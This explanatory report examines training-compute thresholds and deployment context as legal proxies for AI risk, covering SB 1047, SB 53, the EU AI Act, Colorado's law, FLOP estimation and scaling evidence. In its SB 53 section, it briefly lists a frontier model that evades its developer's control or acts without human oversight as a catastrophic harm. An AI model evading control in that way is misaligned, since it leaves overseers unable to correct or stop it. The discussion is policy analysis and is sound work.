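# Compute Thresholds and Deployment Context as Proxies for AI Risk

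## What a proxy for AI risk is, and the two that lawmakers chose

A compute threshold is a legal rule that singles out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Rules based on deployment context single out AI systems by what people use them for and whom the results affect. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used both to decide which AI products should carry special duties. Training computation and deployment context are proxies, meaning observable features that lawmakers use in place of a risk they cannot observe directly, though neither is dangerous in itself.

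Researchers disagree about how good these proxies are. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds three camps on compute alone: those who favor thresholds if lawmakers design them well, those who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would accept them only alongside a more direct measure of risk.

### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. During training, a computer runs the model on a great deal of data and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Most training happens in one long run, called pre-training, on a large and varied body of data. Developers then usually train the model further in smaller rounds, such as fine-tuning on examples of a specific task. Inference is using the finished model to produce an answer when someone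 gives it a question or a document.

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which engineers can count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

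Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations (a figure that appears in several laws and bills) would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the hardware for a training run of that size would cost roughly $70 million in 2024, excluding salaries and any computing outside the final run.

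A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing if a competitor releases a better one. A statute needs a more stable definition, so several laws define frontier models by their training compute.

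### Why a law needs a proxy

To act on risk directly, a regulator would have to know how likely each model is to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm would be, which nobody can determine from the model's parameters.

No one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training starts. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right about the measurement, but the outcomes that matter to a regulator are often all-or-nothing, such as whether a self-driving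 car crashes.

Testing a finished model can show that it has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt, a new tool or more fine-tuning might bring it out later. Some of the most worrying abilities are also the hardest to test for. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, takes rare expertise and involves information that governments keep secret.

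Even an evaluator who knew everything a model could do would still be uncertain about its risk. Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how able they are, on whether the technology favors attackers or defenders, and on how well a society's institutions cope with attacks and failures. A model can therefore become more or less dangerous over time even if its parameters don't change.

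Legislators in other fields face the same difficulty and use numerical thresholds. The Joint California Policy Working Group, a panel of experts that advised the state's governor, defines a threshold in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision from the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the European Union get extra duties under the Digital Services Act. A bank with $249 billion is not noticeably safer than one with $251 billion. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary in this way because risk mostly varies by degrees.

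### Two bills from 2024

Two American states reached for different proxies in the same year, because their legislators had different harms in mind.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have applied to AI models based on the compute and money used to train them. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

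Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system of any size counts as high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things like a job, a loan, housing or health care. The bill targeted algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age or disability. The governor signed it on May 17, 2024 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces its provisions from January 1, 2027.

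Whether compute or deployment context is a good proxy for AI risk depends on the harm in question. A program that ranks job applicants might take so little compute to train that a threshold would not cover it, yet still turn away thousands of people unfairly. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that for bias and discrimination the type of application should usually decide which rules apply. But a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen might never be used in hiring, so rules triggered by that use would not cover it.

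### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California has since defined harm on the largest scale in law through SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). SB 53 is a successor to SB 1047 that the California State Assembly's committee analysis calls much narrower, with transparency as its main tool.

The statute, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), ties catastrophic risk to what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether that is developing, storing, using or deploying it. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that this activity will contribute, in a material way, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

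- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk: risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

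Under this wording, the harm has to come from one incident, so a thousand separate small frauds do not count as a catastrophic risk, however large the total loss. The wording covers development and storage as well as deployment, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer uses it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on the proxy, because it covers only frontier models, which the bill defines by training compute. Under a literal reading, a model below the compute threshold could help to kill a thousand people and still not meet the definition. A test of how well compute tracks catastrophe has to drop the frontier-model condition and keep the criteria for casualties, damage, a single incident and the listed conduct. California's legislators wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic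 risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Four tests of a proxy

A proxy for AI risk should predict that risk, be available early to regulators and companies, give the same result no matter who measures it, and be hard for companies to evade.

How well a proxy predicts risk matters most and is the hardest to establish. The case for compute, as Heim and Koessler describe it, is that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats inputs as only a proxy for what a system can do. It uses pre-training as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and lists deployment context among the other factors that may matter.

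The requirements a law can impose depend on when its proxy can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and usually does so to plan its budget. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the effects on the public appear only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a law can hardly require a company to have handled its training data in a certain way if the company learns only after release that the law covers it.

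Compute is easier to measure than deployment context because it can be counted, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes that the industry has no standard method of counting it. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so someone other than the developer could check the figure. Whether an AI system was a "substantial factor" in refusing a loan is more a matter of judgment. The working group's example from New York shows why outside checks are worth having. An AI rule there left companies to decide whether it covered them, and a great many concluded that it did not.

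Defenders of compute as a proxy are most confident that it is hard to evade. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model, if its methods stay the same. Benchmark scores lack this protection, because a developer might deliberately lower a model's score without making the model less capable. Still, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute, or may outsource some of it.

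These demands conflict. Bommasani writes that training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy, while statistics on how people use a released model may reflect risk well but are hard to get. SB 53 favors convenience. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can know early that the law covers them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The list does not include how well a definition predicts harm.

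### False negatives and false positives

A rule can miss a dangerous model (a false negative) or catch a harmless one (a false positive). A bad rule can produce many errors of both kinds, as the working group's objection to sorting developers by company size illustrates. A headcount threshold could miss leading AI companies, some of which employed relatively few people in 2025, and catch huge firms in other industries that were only trying AI out.

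Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 models are dangerous and that a rule flags 10 models, of which 4 are dangerous and 6 are harmless. The rule has produced 6 false positives and 1 false negative, and has sorted the other 93 models correctly. A rule that flagged nothing would sort 95 correctly, even though it would miss all 5 dangerous models. When danger is rare, the share of models sorted correctly is therefore almost no help in judging whether a rule is useful.

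What matters is the cost of each kind of error. Assume, generously, that flagging a dangerous model is enough to prevent the harm, and count only the cost of mistakes, in arbitrary units:

| Cost of one false positive | Cost of one false negative | Flag nothing | Flag 10 | Flag all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 95 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 26 | 95 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,006 | 95 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 | 320 | 4,750 |

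If missing a danger is no worse than making a needless check, the rule is worse than having no rule. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the rule is clearly worth having. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the one miss that remains under the rule outweighs the needless checks the rule avoids, and checking every model becomes the best choice. People who expect catastrophe from AI and people who expect ordinary product failures can therefore agree on how accurate a rule is and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

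No regulator can fill in this table for real models. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given amount of compute, so lawmakers must guess whether a threshold is too low (too many false positives) or too high (too many false negatives). They will also tend to hear about false positives sooner, because a company will complain at once about a pointless burden, while a false negative may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

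### Filters and final judgments

In the last row of the table, the rule makes the same mistakes as before, but each false positive is weighted 50 instead of 1, so the rule does more harm than good. A false positive could become that much more harmful if a flag meant "do not release this model" instead of "test this model". A crude proxy may therefore be adequate for choosing which models to examine but indefensible as the final judgment on what to require of them.

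The main argument for compute thresholds is that they can serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler propose that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less definitive duties. Compute would identify the models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Their model comes partly from environmental law. An American ecological risk assessment begins by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and a full study follows only if it does.

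The California working group concludes that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive initial filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes their purpose as pre-selecting potentially dangerous models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds by their function as well as by what they measure. Actual bills separate these functions less clearly. Under SB 1047, crossing the threshold would by itself have obliged a developer to secure the model, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol, but the ban on release depended on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

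Heim and Koessler argue, in part, that Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024, overlooks this limited role. Their reply works well against the objection that some large models are harmless, since a later test can clear those models, though someone has to run it. The reply is much weaker against the objection that some models below the threshold are dangerous, because the later test examines only the models that the threshold flags. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they look to other regulation to address part of that problem.

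## How training compute is counted and what a threshold triggers

A duty that starts at 10^26 operations is only as definite as the method used to count them. Developers estimate the total rather than counting each operation, using either the model's design or the hardware that trained it.

### Counting from the model's design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

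C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act, give this formula for typical large language models.

A mixture-of-experts model has groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token, when estimating such a model's training compute.

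DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The whole model has 671 billion parameters. Using that number in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times the correct figure and would wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

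The formula ignores some of the computation a model uses to relate the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap of about 6% hardly matters here, but it would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

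### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach during training. In language-model training it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

The Commission works through an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. It takes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilization:

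200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The 50% utilization figure is an assumption. At 25%, the total would fall to about 5 × 10^22, below the 10^23 mark that the Commission uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The developer has the real figure, but an outsider often has to guess.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the estimate has to use the peak speed for the format the developer used.

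Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both results and use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). The Commission instead lets providers use any method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 without breaking the guidelines. This gap is narrow, since the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate an error of 30% amounts to a few months of growth.

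### What crossing a threshold triggers

The main American and European rules use two numbers, 10^25 and 10^26, but attach quite different duties to them.

| Rule | Models covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about training, report on security, share results of adversarial tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
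| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow a safety protocol, hire a yearly auditor | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
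| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents within 72 hours; above $500 million in revenue, also register and publish a safety framework | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted, starts in 2027 |

The dates for Europe come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the New York duties, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the Illinois law with the California and New York laws.

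DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the California and New York thresholds. It would also have been below the general threshold in the 2023 executive order and the threshold in SB 1047. The executive order had a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which DeepSeek-V3 exceeded, but it applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and DeepSeek-V3 is a language model. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below the general American ones.

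European law still covers DeepSeek-V3 as a general-purpose model. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Commission also considers how broad a model's abilities are, so it excludes a system trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech and includes a model below the threshold if its abilities are unusually broad.

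The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A company can contest the presumption, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results, but it has to supply the evidence and meet its duties while the Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with safeguards still has risks to manage. California's SB 53 defines any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model, however weak it turns out to be, so a company has no presumption to rebut.

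In California, a small company that crosses the compute threshold has fewer duties than a large one. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York uses the same revenue cutoff to divide its duties.

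### What goes into the total

Both formulas can be used only after someone has decided which work to count. That decision was fairly easy when nearly all the compute went into one large pre-training run, but it is getting harder.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning adds little compute, usually about 1%. The most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also point out that developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so including fine-tuning would mean constant recounting.

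The argument that post-training uses little compute is weaker than it was. Erben and colleagues, whose group includes Heim, report that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went into post-training, and say they probably would not have anticipated this a year earlier. Post-training can also matter far more than its share of compute suggests. Heim and Koessler accept that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting post-training compute does not necessarily solve this problem, because if 1% more compute improves a model as much as a tenfold increase would, the total still rises by only 1%.

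Lawmakers have nonetheless chosen to count more than the original training run. Under SB 53, the total also includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's test for systemic risk uses cumulative compute, which the Commission reads, as a general rule, as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

For reinforcement learning, the count depends heavily on how training compute is defined. The model attempts a task many times, and training then strengthens whatever scored well. The attempts themselves don't change the model's parameters, so a count limited to parameter updates would exclude them. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Producing one move for training took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11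 FLOP, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the games reflected the program's abilities at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

The Commission's general rule seems to lead to the same result, but it leaves out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts.

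Synthetic data, or training material generated by an AI model, raises a similar problem. If the data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including for samples that the developer threw away. Its example is a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Suppose that the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and that all the samples are the same length. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so the 100 samples take 200 units of compute. Training on 10 of them, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 60 units, which is all that the 6 × N × D formula would include.

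Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the compute count, because another developer could reuse it just like human-written text and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. The Commission's guidelines exempt synthetic data that is public, so a developer could apparently lower its total just by publishing the data. They also exempt the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

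Failed experiments don't count either. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it, and Erben and colleagues would ignore abandoned branches of training. This makes sense for an experiment that taught the engineers to write better code, but it is less clearly right when a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best one. The four rejected versions apparently don't count, even though they helped to find the best one in much the same way as the 90 rejected samples, which do count.

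Merged models produce the largest disagreement. A developer can average the parameters of several models, or use existing models as the experts in a new mixture-of-experts model. Suppose it builds such a model from ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission tells providers to include the compute behind all the weights they combine, which would make the total 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten compute figures, 10^25, because combining models doesn't necessarily create abilities that none of them had. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, as do the European and American thresholds.

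### When someone else modifies the model

If a model's parameters are public, another company can download the model and train it further. Someone then has to decide whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company could use as much compute on its changes as DeepSeek used to train V3 before it became responsible for the modified model.

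The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. Under a single fixed threshold, a company could change a small model drastically without reaching it. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The rule is meant to cover changes that significantly affect a model's capabilities or risk, and Heim and Koessler's figures suggest that developers can make such changes with a few percent of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

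The original developer doesn't get this allowance. Everything it does to the model after the start of the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model and adds to its compute total. The same fine-tuning could therefore push the original developer's total over 10^25 but create no duties for an outsider.

California's legislators tried two other solutions. AGORA's text of SB 1047 sets a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model. That is 30% of the compute of an original model right at the 10^26 threshold, close to the European fraction, but a smaller share for larger models. SB 53 instead counts each developer's own compute, defining a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, enough to meet the threshold. Read literally, this means that a company that uses little compute to fine-tune another developer's frontier model has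 a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, so it has none of the duties.

### An estimate before training starts

Counting compute this carefully would be hard to justify if regulators could measure something better in time. Heim and Koessler argue for compute as a first filter partly because developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. A regulator can use that estimate to require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the parameters.

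The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure of this one to three weeks before the run begins. They warn that a notice at that stage has limited value for assessing risk because there is no trained model to assess yet, and they suggest further reports once training is complete and once the model is final. This weakness is tolerable because the threshold serves as a first filter.

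A bigger problem is that the early estimate can be wrong, especially as developers put more compute into later stages. Suppose a model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of pre-training, and its developer then devotes 20% of the final total to reinforcement learning, bringing that total to about 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer hadn't planned this from the start, the regulator would first hear of the model after most of its training was over. The Commission therefore tells providers below the threshold to keep tracking their totals for as long as the model exists.

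A filter also has to let through few enough models for the regulator to examine. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25, which a regulator might be able to examine closely, to about 2,000, which would be too many.

### Can outsiders check the figure?

Heim and Koessler also prefer compute because a cloud company can verify how much was used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. This is an advantage over capability tests, which may require access to the model. Outside checks are therefore possible, but regulators have so far done little to make them happen.

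*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of them has set up an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. An EU notification consists mainly of an estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

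Checking a figure that a company has declared is the easier task. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the design-based and hardware-based estimates, since a large gap between them may mean that something is missing. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That test would cast suspicion on efficient models as well, because a developer can get unusual performance either by hiding compute or by finding a better way to train.

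Finding an undeclared training run is much harder. Erben and colleagues list several options: making cloud companies verify who their large customers are, keeping a register of big computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. It is also unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities a right to the cloud companies' data.

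Ansari reviews the technical tools, and the ones that work today work best on people who aren't trying to hide. Cloud companies' billing records already contain most of what a regulator would want, but each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out chips that a developer owns. That last gap is serious when leading developers build their own clusters, as xAI did in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large data center, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

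Splitting up the training weakens each of these tools. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly among ten cloud companies, each company sees a run of 10^25 and has no reason to report that its customer has crossed an American threshold. Splitting the run doesn't exempt the developer, since the laws count the model's total compute wherever the training took place, but it makes it less likely that anyone will notice the crossing.

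Splitting pre-training across sites makes it less efficient, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between sites are slower than connections within one. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which is inference, and Erben and colleagues note that smaller, separate sites can handle inference efficiently. As developers move more of their training compute into reinforcement learning, outsiders will probably find the total harder to check.

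Meters built into the chips would avoid the problem, because they would count operations wherever the chips were. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed designs against cheating, because software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

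## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

A count of training compute, however accurate, is useful to a regulator only if it predicts how dangerous the model is. It can do so only through the chain Heim and Koessler describe, in which more compute lowers the model's prediction error (the pretraining loss), lower error brings greater general ability, and greater general ability brings particular dangers, such as breaking into computer networks. The evidence that compute lowers loss is strong, but the evidence for the later steps is patchier.

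The correlation between compute and danger also weakens with each step. If the errors at each step are independent, it is the product of the three steps' correlations. Even if each of those were 0.8, the product would be about 0.5, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in danger.

### From compute to pretraining loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls with scale so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

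L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for compute. E, about 1.69, is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no one can predict text perfectly. A and B are constants of about 406 and 411. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, the law gives these losses:

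| Training compute | Loss above the minimum | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.11 | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted part of the data and got noticeably different constants, but in their fit a tenfold increase still removes about a third of the avoidable error. The shape of the curve is therefore better established than the numbers in it. The rows for 10^25 and 10^26 extrapolate well beyond the models in the original fit.

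The law holds for models with the same architecture and training method, trained on the same kind of text and tested on similar text. Even then, total compute alone doesn't determine the loss. DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with roughly equal compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Dividing the compute differently between parameters and data therefore lowered the loss by about three quarters as much as a tenfold increase in compute would at that scale.

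Heim and Koessler write that compute is directly related to capability when the architecture and training algorithm are held constant. But a legal threshold has to compare models from rival companies that use different architectures, data and methods, and often keep them secret.

### From loss to general ability

A model that predicts text better, as measured by a lower loss, usually answers questions better too. Losses are hard to compare between developers because their models split text into tokens differently, so most studies compare compute directly with test scores.

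*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares models' test scores with estimates of their training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little or no better than random guessing, and some did worse because they could not handle the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise was around 17 points, but individual models' scores varied much more around the trend. Both trends exclude many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

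A much larger study found a smaller role for compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined why 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored differently on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 45% among 122 models from ten major developers. The developer explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, and the individual model accounted for a further 32% to 47%.

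The average effect of compute was still large. A tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Single models can depart far from this average, however, which is a problem for a threshold. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP, just at the European threshold, could therefore score as well as an inefficient one from the same company trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American thresholds.

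Any single test is a narrow measure, so Epoch AI also combines dozens of tests into a capabilities index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 tests. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a common scale, so that a model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The calculation does not use compute, so the index can be used to test whether compute predicts capability without assuming that it does.

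Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute, but also with release date. Data quality and training methods improved every year as compute grew, so a raw correlation between compute and capability partly reflects those improvements. Epoch's capabilities index is also least informative about compute for the models that regulators care about most. Compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, particularly recent ones, according to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

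### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even if compute tracks average ability well, a threshold could be in the wrong place if dangerous abilities arrive in jumps, as GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects many more tasks with this pattern, on which performance stayed flat across smaller models and then rose in a way that extending the flat trend could not have predicted.

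Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo worked out the objection about all-or-nothing scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long, that a model gets a mark only if all ten are right, and that its errors are independent. Its chance of a mark is then its accuracy on a single token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
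|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

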